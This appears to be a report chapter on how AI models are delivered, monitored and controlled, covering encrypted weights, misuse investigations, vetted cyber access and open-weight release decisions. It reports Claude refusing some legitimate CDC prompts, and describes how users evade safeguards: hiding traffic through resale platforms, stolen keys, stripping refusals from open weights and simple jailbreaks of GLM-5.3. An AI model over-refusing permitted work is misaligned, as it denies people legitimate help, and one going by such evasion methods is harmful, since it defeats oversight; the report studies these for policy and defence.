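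A cloud partner can even run the model inside the customer's building. Wheatley's *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (2026) reports that AWS began offering Claude through what it calls AI Factories in December 2026. The customer provides the premises and power, AWS installs and operates the system, and AWS and Anthropic say that neither of them can see the customer's data. The Turkish bank Akbank is an early user. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models are becoming available in the same way. When Google announced on-premises Gemini models in 2025, TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* noted that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offered its latest models on premises.

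An AI Factory gives the customer privacy but little independence, because AWS still runs the machines. A customer should also ask how the 30-day rule works there. The rule covers models including Claude Fable, which AWS offers in some regions, so somebody has to store the prompts.

Running a self-hosted model on an isolated network suits customers such as banks and armed forces, because requests never leave the customer's premises. The customer authenticates users, keeps the logs and decides whether to filter anything, all on its own servers. The developer can supply safety tools with the model, as Google did with its on-premises Gemini in 2025 according to SiliconANGLE (2025), but it cannot see whether they catch anything. The customer also has to bring in updates by hand. Google tells customers of its isolated cloud product to download the software elsewhere, carry it in on a portable drive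 and verify that nobody has altered it. If the weights are readable, a customer that dislikes an update can decline to install it and keep using the old model.

A model built into a phone or car runs on the device's own chips. Shevlane gives the example of a driverless car, which cannot depend on always having a good connection. The device's maker can change the model through software updates, as Tesla did with its driver-assistance features, but only when the device connects. The model's developer may have even less control, because a different company often makes the device and decides which updates to send.

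Whoever runs an open-weight model handles the whole request and can choose or remove the filters, which is the main argument against publishing the weights of a dangerous model. Many customers pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model for them. That company can log, refuse or end their requests much as a developer could, but the customer can take the same model to another host.

### Encrypted weights and protected hardware

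A developer that wants to keep some control over a self-hosted model can require a licence check. The software contacts a licence server, perhaps each time it starts, and runs only if the server confirms that the customer's licence is still valid. Shevlane noted that a time-limited licence would let a developer revoke access, but thought this less secure than having the developer host the model. If the weights are stored on the customer's disk in readable form, a competent engineer can load them into software that skips the check.

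Encrypting the weights prevents this until the model has to run. As *Confidential Inference Paper*, published by Anthropic, explains, a computer needs the decrypted weights to calculate an answer, because methods of calculating with encrypted numbers are still too slow for large models. Engineers therefore decrypt the weights only inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the hardware closes off even from the machine's own administrator. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes how this works on the company's chips:

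1. The developer encrypts the weights, prepares the software that will run them and writes a policy saying which hardware and software may receive the key.
2. It lodges the key and the policy with a key service, which can be in the customer's own building.
3. The customer's operator starts the developer's software on an approved machine.
4. A verifier sends the machine a random number that it will use only once. The machine returns signed measurements of its processor, graphics chips and software, tied to that number so that nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one.
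5. If the measurements match the policy, the key service sends the key into the protected environment.
6. The software decrypts the weights there and starts accepting requests.

Step 4 is called attestation. The customer owns the machine and may store the key, but the developer writes the policy and can disable the key. According to NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, a model whose key is disabled should fail the next time it starts. A model that is already running has its key, so it could presumably keep running until someone restarts it, unless the developer has added another check.

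Google sells a version of Gemini that runs on the customer's own certified server but needs a constant internet connection to Google. If the connection is lost for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the model shuts down until the connection returns. A hospital that bought this version to protect itself against internet failures would be protected for only the first 30 minutes of each one.

Working offline for longer takes preparation. A key service on the premises lets a machine restart without contacting the developer, but the verifier also needs current reference data to check that the chip is genuine and the software is approved. Intel offers a local check for NVIDIA's graphics chips, but it still relies on NVIDIA's online service for this data. If the data expires or is missing, attestation fails and the model does not start.

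The cloud company Cirrascale went further in April 2026 with a Gemini server that can run without an outside connection. In VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), its chief executive, Dave Driggers, said that the model exists only in memory that empties when the power goes off. If someone tampers with the protections, the machine shuts down, records the violation and has to go back to one of the suppliers. To get a new version of Gemini, the customer briefly connects the server over a private line or has Cirrascale replace the server. Google presumably cannot switch off a disconnected server, so it relies on the machine to shut itself down. Buyers should ask how the model is restored after a power cut.

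Encrypted weights also make maintenance harder. Updating a server's firmware changes its measurements, and NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* requires new reference values before the key service releases production keys again. This also applies to emergency repairs, so a technician who fixes a server at night may find that the model will not start until somebody approves the change. Similarly, a new control unit would not work in a Deere tractor until a dealer had paired it.

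The customer also has to trust software it may not be able to inspect. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the method does not protect against malicious software from the model's developer, an application that logs what users type, or a dishonest administrator of the key service. The customer can reduce the risk from the developer's software by blocking outgoing connections or paying for an independent audit, but it cannot block every connection if the model needs one to keep running.

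Developers can use the same hardware to protect customers of a hosted model. In September 2026, the Canadian developer Cohere introduced a version of its Model Vault service that, it says, prevents even Cohere from reading customers' prompts. Each answer comes with a report that lets the customer check the hardware and software that produced it, although Kerner found it unclear whether the system takes fresh measurements for every request or only when it starts. *From Models to Services*, a 2026 survey of hosted-model security, points out that customers cannot turn on or verify this kind of protection unless the provider lets them. Cohere gave up much of its ability to observe how customers use the model, but it can still withdraw the model because it runs the service.

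By the end of 2026, the technology works well enough for ordinary business use. The slowdown on NVIDIA's Hopper chips is below 7 per cent for most requests, according to the survey. The technology is weakest against an attacker who has the machine and plenty of time. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that the weights sit unencrypted in the graphics chip's memory, behind access controls, because decrypting them for every calculation would take too long. NVIDIA does not claim that its method stops physical attacks, or attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing.

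Tools that would let any developer lock its weights to approved machines are less mature. OPAQUE, a protected-hardware company, released an open standard for this in September 2026. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the release was a preview for developers and that its 91 public tests used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real hardware. But an attacker who has extracted a signing key from a chip can produce signatures that look as valid as the chip's own.

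Customers may also get an older model. Google's documentation for its connected version lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, whereas AWS offers several of Anthropic's most advanced models on premises.

### The six methods compared

The table covers what a developer can do technically. A contract may forbid some of it, or give the developer rights that it has no technical means to enforce.

| Delivery method | Observe | Refuse | Change | Restrict | Withdraw | How fast the developer can act | What the customer can do without the developer |
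|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the developer | Yes, unless protected hardware hides the content | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Seconds to minutes | Nothing with this model; it can switch to another |
| Hosted by a cloud partner | Depends on the partner | Through the model's training and filters the partner runs | With the partner | With the partner | With the partner | As fast as the partner acts | Nothing with this model; it can switch to another |
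| Self-hosted on an isolated network, with readable weights | No | Only through training and supplied filters, which the customer can remove | Only if the customer installs an update | No | No | At the next delivery, if the customer accepts it | Run, copy and alter the model indefinitely |
| Self-hosted with encrypted weights or a licence check | Usually only whether the machine checks in | Through training and filters inside the package | Through a new version | Through the terms of the key or licence | Yes, by refusing the key or licence | Half an hour after contact ends on Google's connected version; otherwise at the next restart or expiry | Run the model until the next check |
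| Built into a device | Only what the device reports | Through training and built-in filters | By update | By update | By update, if the device connects | Hours to months | Use the model offline and, on some devices, decline updates |
| Open-weight | No | Only through training, which users can undo | No; it can only publish a new version | No | No | Never, for existing copies | Run, copy and alter the model, or move it to another host |

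A developer worried mainly about misuse loses the most by giving up hosting, because it can no longer see requests or use them to improve its filters. Encrypting the weights mainly protects the developer's intellectual property and lets it end access. The developer still can't see requests, so if it sells an encrypted model to a customer it doesn't know, it may never learn of misuse that would justify ending access.

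### A hospital's choice

An American hospital might want a model for two jobs. One is to draft discharge summaries, which a doctor corrects before signing. The other is to read the notes of patients arriving in the emergency department and warn staff about dangerous combinations of medicines. The hospital could use an API or host a model itself.

Privacy does not rule out the API. HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, lets a hospital share patient records with a contractor that signs a suitable agreement. Anthropic offers one for its own API, but a hospital using Bedrock would need Amazon's terms instead. Anthropic's agreement excludes some features, including stored files and batch processing, and does not promise that all data will be deleted immediately. Notes about an overdose or a poisoning could conceivably trigger a safety filter, and Anthropic may keep flagged text for up to two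 years. If the hospital cannot accept that, it needs a model on its own machines. It would then have to secure those machines itself, and many hospitals have been hacked.

The two jobs need different levels of reliability. A service that works 99.9 per cent of the time is still down for almost nine hours a year. That hardly matters for discharge summaries, which a doctor can write by hand, but it matters much more in the emergency department. Self-hosting is not necessarily more reliable. Google's connected version of Gemini runs on a single machine per deployment, so a serious fault or a long internet failure would stop it.

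Adding a backup reduces downtime more than slightly improving the main system. If two systems are each down 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and their failures are unrelated, both would be down at once for less than an hour a year. The failures of an API and a self-hosted model that needs the internet are related, because one broken cable can stop both.

For a hospital with few engineers, updates are a reason to choose the API, because the developer fixes faults and improves the filters itself. But the hospital has less say over when the model's behaviour changes. If it had readable weights on its own machines, it could test a new version on old patient notes for a month and keep the existing one if the results were worse. It would need staff to do that testing and to notice when the old model's knowledge of medicines had gone out of date.

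On these facts, the hospital should use the API for discharge summaries. For the emergency department, it could use the API as the main system and keep a smaller open-weight model on its own machines as a backup, if that model passes the same clinical tests. If the hospital cannot maintain a backup, staff should keep checking medicines as they do now and treat the model's warnings as an extra check. A sealed model on the premises makes sense mainly if the hospital needs a proprietary model's abilities but cannot let patient notes leave the building.

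Whichever option it chooses, the hospital should disconnect the system from the internet for an hour during the trial, restart it while it is still offline, and check what still works. An hour is long enough to expose a 30-minute limit like Google's, and the restart would show whether the model can get its key without outside help.

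## Monitoring use and cutting off misuse

If the hospital chooses an API, its patient notes will pass through the same servers as requests from fraudsters and hackers. The developer has its best chance of catching misuse on those servers, but it has to find a few harmful requests among millions of ordinary ones.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the U.S. Department of War, the commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to behave well, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes stop it, and requires customers to agree to a usage policy. The policy gives Anthropic grounds to close an account but can't block anything itself.

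### From a flagged request to a ban

Classifiers screen requests first, because there are too many for staff to read. Since harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests a day and 100 of them are seriously harmful. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless ones will raise about 10,000 alarms a day, of which only 95 will be real. A developer that closed an account after every alarm would mostly be cutting off innocent customers.

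Developers also have milder responses than cutting off access. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, may block a suspicious cybersecurity request, slow it down or send it to a different model. Human investigators handle more serious cases. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, they usually review what an account did and how, then try to establish who is behind it, ban the accounts involved and use what they learned to improve the safeguards. Some leads come from outside the company. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation of a Cambodian scam network that began with a tip from WhatsApp.

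A fraud that Anthropic found in April 2026 shows why it keeps prompts and examines many of them together. A China-based studio was using Claude to play fictitious people on more than 20 dating apps that the studio advertised as fully human. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and the fraud became clear only from the pattern across conversations.

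A blocked request can also lead investigators to a larger operation. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from regions where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform had used a zero-retention service to hide the researchers' requests. Anthropic banned the accounts and helped take down the networks that carried the traffic, but the operator was back within days.

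Bans can fail because banned users can easily open new accounts. When an account shows signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, Anthropic can demand proof of identity and ban anyone who doesn't provide it. It also tries to link groups of accounts to one organisation so it can close them together.

### What developers have reported

OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks in the 20 months or so to October 2025, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Anthropic has analysed 832 of the accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, leaving out those with too little detail to study. The two figures can't be compared, since a network may consist of one account or several thousand.

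OpenAI concluded in its 2025 report that attackers were adding AI to "old playbooks" to work faster, without gaining new offensive abilities. Anthropic's September 2026 report is more alarming. In most of the hacking operations it covers, Claude carried out or coordinated the work while people chose the targets and looked through what they had stolen. One group in China, which included two undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations. The change is probably real, because models improved a lot between the two reports. But each company picked its own cases, so the comparison is rough.

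A developer often sees only part of an operation. OpenAI found that an influence operation, probably Russian, had returned after an earlier ban and was using ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who also used more than one model. Banning such people may only send them elsewhere, but that can still help if the models they turn to are weaker. Anthropic found that a researcher working on dangerous bird-flu viruses used only its weaker models, because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked such work. It estimates that the weaker models gave mostly clerical help.

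Figures on how quickly developers notice misuse are scarce, and the best evidence is how long a few operations lasted. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one company's stolen API key for about three weeks, and an activist attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen keys. These cases are hard to spot because the traffic appears to come from a paying customer with a clean record. Revoking a stolen key stops the thief, but it also stops the customer's software until someone installs a new key.

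A developer's report can't include misuse the developer never noticed. Anthropic says its published cases "aren't typical misuse", so they don't show how common misuse is or how many bans were mistakes. Outsiders can rarely check who was behind an operation, because the evidence is in private traffic. Developers also have reasons to look vigilant. The broadcaster WDBO noted that Anthropic published its September report while planning to sell shares to the public, and two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over the industry's conduct. The report does include embarrassing details, such as the banned operator's quick return, which make it more believable. But only an independent auditor with a random sample of flagged and unflagged accounts could estimate how much misuse Anthropic misses and how often it bans the wrong people.

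### Anthropic's vetted access for cybersecurity

Filters work badly in cybersecurity because a person testing a system with the owner's permission asks for much the same help as an attacker. Anthropic came to a similar conclusion about some biology after finding researchers who used Claude to redesign toxins, apparently for medicines. The same work could have produced poisons, and a classifier could not reliably detect their intent. In such fields, a developer has to know something about the person asking.

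In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave its most capable model to a small group of organisations that secure critical software. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes the company's plans to widen that access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now has three tiers, and members get Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with fewer cybersecurity blocks. Everyone else can still use Claude to review code and fix known faults.

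| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit; an individual's access covers one person | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems to find weaknesses, and developing tools for them | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
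| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access needs a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must provide their registration details and describe their security work. Red Team Access requires more evidence. An established testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm with neither must have been in business for a year, employ two certified testers and provide a recent report or client reference. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government.

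Applicants also have to protect their accounts. Members must replace API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 even the lowest tier will stop accepting long-lived keys. If the key stolen by the ShinyHunters thieves had expired after a week, they would have had to steal another. Data retention is compulsory unless the organisation has an exemption. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the stored data in cloud systems they control.

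Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems. A security firm needs separate permission to use the model for its clients, and it cannot yet offer them a product that lets them prompt the model themselves. Every tier forbids uses such as extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data, and members are subject to the same biology filters as other users.

Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Serving customers without approval is also grounds for removal. An organisation that exceeds its user limit in the API console loses the special access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. Rejected applicants may reapply after seven days, but the programme's published rules include no way to appeal to anyone outside Anthropic.

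Vetting can be quick. Under an earlier version of the programme, Anthropic approved a researcher about three hours after Claude blocked their work, according to the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). The newsletter guessed that public work tied to a known organisation counted most towards approval. A capable beginner with no publications would presumably have a harder time.

Anthropic may also turn away an organisation that has done nothing wrong, because of where it operates or whom it serves. It considers whether a government could force the organisation to hand over access, and it is more cautious about firms that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or police.

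OpenAI's rival programme, Daybreak, shows how vetted users can lose access through a vendor's mistake. It has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for more advanced testing, which only organisations can apply for. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must pass a government ID check and have a physical security key, and can lose their approval if they no longer have a qualifying key registered. In 2026 a fault in OpenAI's verification process led it to remove some individuals from the Blue tier. OpenAI apologised but told them to reapply, without guaranteeing that they would get back in. Its support staff can't override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. Losing access could badly hurt a security analyst who is responding to an attack, so anyone who relies on such a programme should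 have a second tool ready.

### The CDC's refused prompts

AI systems also refuse some legitimate requests from public bodies. In 2025 the general commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The agency studies dangerous diseases, so its questions may well have resembled those that Anthropic's safeguards are meant to block.

When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with outside partners and the government to let the CDC use the model in a way that suited the agency's mission and expertise. An email in the court record described the issue as "now almost resolved". Government lawyers later raised the episode repeatedly in the lawsuit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the record suggesting that the CDC considered the restrictions malicious or even careless, or that it was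 unhappy with how Anthropic handled them.

Anthropic had every reason to answer a federal agency like the CDC quickly. Most customers lack that advantage, and a small laboratory with the same problem might have got no further than a support form. Before signing a contract, such a laboratory should test the model on some of its real questions and find out who at the developer can correct a mistaken block and how long that takes.

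### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In 2025, Microsoft cut off services, including AI, to an Israeli intelligence unit, a rare case of a vendor enforcing its terms against a state. The case concerned cloud storage more than AI models. In May, before the cutoff, Microsoft (2025) had reported finding no breach of its terms by the Israeli military.

On 6 August 2025, *The Guardian* and *+972 Magazine* reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's intelligence arm, had been storing huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2022. Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate. On 25 September the company's president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of *The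 Guardian*'s account, and that its terms had long forbidden mass surveillance of civilians.

Microsoft investigated without opening any of the customer's files. It reviewed its own accounts, documents and messages, which showed how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services. Smith thanked *The Guardian*, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain under its privacy commitments. This limit protected the customer's privacy, but it also meant that Microsoft acted only after journalists had detected much of the misuse.

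The inquiry ended in 2026. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* notes that nobody had examined what the military data contained. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026) reports that Microsoft will improve its checks before it signs national security contracts. That seems sensible, because Microsoft has promised not to look at its customers' data after they sign.

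The cut-off probably did not stop the surveillance. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* quotes *The Guardian*'s finding that the unit appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Israeli military officials told reporters that they had backed up the data and that their operations had suffered no damage. The officials had an interest in saying so, but with seven weeks' warning and another supplier, the unit could easily have moved the data.

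Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, argues that companies may be a necessary check on state surveillance, because courts and government agencies often defer to security services. He also warns that companies able to end abusive programmes could end lawful ones too, and that governments may respond by avoiding private suppliers, especially foreign ones. It is also unclear where a company's responsibility stops, and Berger asks whether Microsoft, if it objects to the surveillance itself, should also worry about Unit 8200's use of Excel or Windows. He wants companies to publish clear policies in advance.

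Microsoft had a rule against mass surveillance before the dispute began, but it wrote the rule, chose the investigators and decided the penalty itself. Vetted-access programmes have the same weakness. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that there are good reasons for tiers but asks who sets them, by what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are refused access. Anthropic publishes much of what it looks for, but its provision for recourse is weaker. A right to reasons and to a second review by someone new would be a small burden compared with the harm of a mistaken ban. Foreign applicants face a further problem because the US government helps review Specialized Access, so a European grid operator may need the approval of a government it has no say in electing.

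### Rival models trained on the answers

A developer that closes an account can't take back the answers its model has already given, and those answers can help to train another model. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model to imitate a strong model's answers to many prompts. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic objects to rivals doing it covertly with Claude.

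Anthropic's September report attributes such campaigns to seven Chinese AI developers. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July 2026, over 23 million by Moonshot in the same period, and more than 12 million by DeepSeek in two weeks of July. At the campaign's peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another.

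The investigation also exposed people who had never chosen to deal with Anthropic. According to the report, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model. Anthropic's investigators therefore saw internal code and working passwords submitted by an engineer who thought they were using Kimi. If the report is right, Moonshot caused that breach, but Anthropic could describe it only because it could read the traffic.

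On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026). *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. Distillation is a standard technique and is not itself illegal, but this defence does not address Anthropic's allegation that the companies gained access through false identities and stolen credentials.

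Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anthropic's counts measure how much the companies collected, so they can't show how much the companies' models improved. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns gathered, but it competes with the companies it accuses.

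Developers can make distillation harder. Anthropic uses classifiers to detect it and shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the transcripts less useful for training. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, another of the seven companies, gave up trying to copy the hacking abilities of the well-protected Claude Fable and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's. Anthropic had seen no attempts on Mythos 5, which was not open to the general public. Strict vetting therefore seems to help, but it also keeps a model from most of the people who could use it well.

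Claude's filters and monitoring do not carry over to a model trained on its answers. The new developer may add safeguards of its own, but Anthropic has no say in them. Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek have all published weights for some of their models, so abilities copied from a hosted model can end up in files that nobody can recall.

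## Deciding whether to publish weights that cannot be recalled

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published the weights of WizardLM-2, then realised they had skipped a required test of how readily the model produced toxic text. They took the files down, but people who had already downloaded the model reposted it elsewhere, as its licence allowed.

If the model had been hosted, Microsoft could have stopped everyone's access until it had run the test. Deleting a published file only prevents further downloads from that page, and copies spread quickly. Z.ai, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, published GLM-5.3 in late August 2026. According to *GLM-5.3*, a post by the small technology firm noze, users had downloaded the original model more than 94,000 times by 2 September. Outsiders had also posted versions converted to run on cheaper machines, and one set of these had a further 74,544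 downloads. Z.ai can delete its own page, but its licence lets other people keep distributing the model. It also cannot delete copies on private disks, and anyone who has one can upload the model again.

### What a licence can enforce

A developer that cannot recall published weights can still restrict their use through its licence, though it may have to go to court to enforce the terms. Two current licences from leading Chinese developers place few limits on use.

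Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 lets anyone use, alter and sell the model, as long as they comply with the law. A company that rents out access to the model needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any twelve months. Very large products must display the name "Kimi K3". A company that uses the model only internally is exempt from both requirements.

Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 is the MIT licence, a short and permissive standard text, with one added clause. The clause, which Brand and Lambert (2026) quote in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, requires a company to pass Z.ai's security review before renting out access to the model if the company and its affiliates together have more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months. Brand and Lambert point out that the licence does not define "affiliates", so a company partly owned by a much larger one may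 not know whether it needs the review.

Neither licence has a clause that lets the developer end it. Moonshot or Z.ai could still argue that a user who breaks a condition has no permission and is infringing copyright. That argument might fail, because courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights, which come from a largely automated process. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, writes more control into its licences. According to Brand and Lambert, the licence for its M3 model prohibits certain uses. An older MiniMax licence lets the company terminate the agreement if a user breaches it.

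A hospital would take a termination notice from MiniMax seriously. If an extortion gang were running the model on stolen computers, MiniMax might not be able to find out where to send the notice, and the gang would ignore it anyway.

Licences can still do some good, because few people can run the largest models themselves. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) puts the minimum memory for GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer has, so many users will rent access from a hosting company instead. A hosting company can be traced and has a reputation to protect, and a licence could require hosts of every size to monitor requests and refuse harmful ones. Z.ai's review covers only the largest companies, which probably have security teams already, and Moonshot's revenue threshold seems designed mainly to make competitors pay.

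### What owners gain and the developer gives up

Published weights would have spared customers like Revolv's most of the trouble, because nobody could have switched the product off. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists privacy, continuity and the freedom to adapt a model to a particular task among the benefits. Researchers can also study the model's inner workings directly, and some of AISI's safety research depends on this.

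Amazon (2026) said it published its Ergo model on 1 December partly because customers wanted control. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives more unusual examples. A broadcaster in New Zealand is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal. Mozilla campaigns for openness, so it naturally chose appealing cases. The models are also small and specialised, and hardly anyone considers them dangerous, so a developer can publish models like these without working through most of the rest of this section.

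Losing the ability to monitor and withdraw a model matters much more when the model is more capable. Anthropic uncovered the dating-app fraud because it could look for patterns across thousands of conversations. If the studio had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no developer would have had those conversations to examine. Patching also becomes voluntary, so anyone who wants to exploit a weakness can keep the old version even if honest users install the corrected one.

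### Safeguards that stay with the weights

People who hold a model's weights can remove the refusals its developer trained into it, and AISI says this is often easy. Even in unmodified models, refusals barely hindered AISI's testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few cybersecurity tasks, but not persistently enough to affect the tests.

A model that never learned something dangerous should be harder to misuse than one that learned it and was then trained to withhold it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with biology. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Before training, a program searched every document for terms associated with biological threats. About 92 per cent of documents had too few of these terms to raise concern and went straight into the training data.

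The researchers tested two filters. The strict one removed every flagged document. The milder one did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage it used a small classifier to pick out the harmless flagged documents and restore them. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

To avoid working with real weapons information, the researchers tested the models on related but harmless biology. The filtered models did no better than chance when they could not compare the possible answers side by side, and their scores in unrelated subjects did not fall. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this training for the full 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier safeguards.

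The filtered models also still lacked the filtered-out knowledge after further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles, whereas the same training quickly undid one of the older methods. A hospital that adapts a published model to its own paperwork could therefore accidentally remove a safeguard of the older kind.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that ten thousand steps of retraining is not much, and that someone able to run a hundred could probably run many more. They suspect that an attacker would find it harder to assemble good training material than to run more steps, since the harmless collection they used came from a project that had cost more than $200,000. Filtering also did not stop a model from using dangerous information included in the prompt. Adding an older safeguard helped with this, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the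 information. The models were also small, and weak even for their size, so the results may not hold for leading models.

Filtering training data seems to work for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. It has worked badly against toxic language and a general willingness to help with harmful requests. Hacking is probably a hard case too, because much of the necessary knowledge is ordinary programming, and a developer that filtered it out would ruin the model for its main customers.

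*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov et al., December 2025) later tested a way to concentrate unwanted knowledge in one part of a model during training so that the developer could delete that part afterwards. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as after a conventional removal method. This is an early result because the models were far smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*.

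Safeguards on the leading open-weight models are much weaker than this research might suggest. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but might resist manipulation better than other Chinese open-weight models.

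Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests to GLM-5.3 and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Only the training is part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the model can run it without the screening and monitoring. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests and never succeeded against Claude with its safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. Some of Claude's safeguards run on Anthropic's servers, so the comparison also partly reflects the advantage of hosting.

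A developer should therefore assume that people will use its published model without refusals. Filtering can justify some confidence that the model lacks particular knowledge if the developer has tried hard to restore that knowledge and failed.

### Comparing a release with what is already available

Supporters of open weights argue that even a model without refusals may do little harm if people can already get the same help elsewhere, such as from a textbook. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues make this argument and propose judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with search engines, closed models and other tools, after allowing for existing defences.

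Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained the larger one to be as capable as it could at dangerous biology and hacking, then compared it with other models. It still did worse than o3, a model OpenAI already hosted, and was at most slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. This was a more demanding test than asking the finished product harmful questions, because it accounted for changes users might make to the model after its release.

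A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights has to compare its dangerous abilities with those of already available models one at a time, because a model that is weaker overall can still be the best available for a particular job. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) reports that Amazon's Ergo scored 38 on an independent index of general ability, against 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone could already download. But in Amazon's own tests on programming tasks from its businesses, Ergo came first among open-weight models, with 65.4 per cent to Kimi's 58.6.

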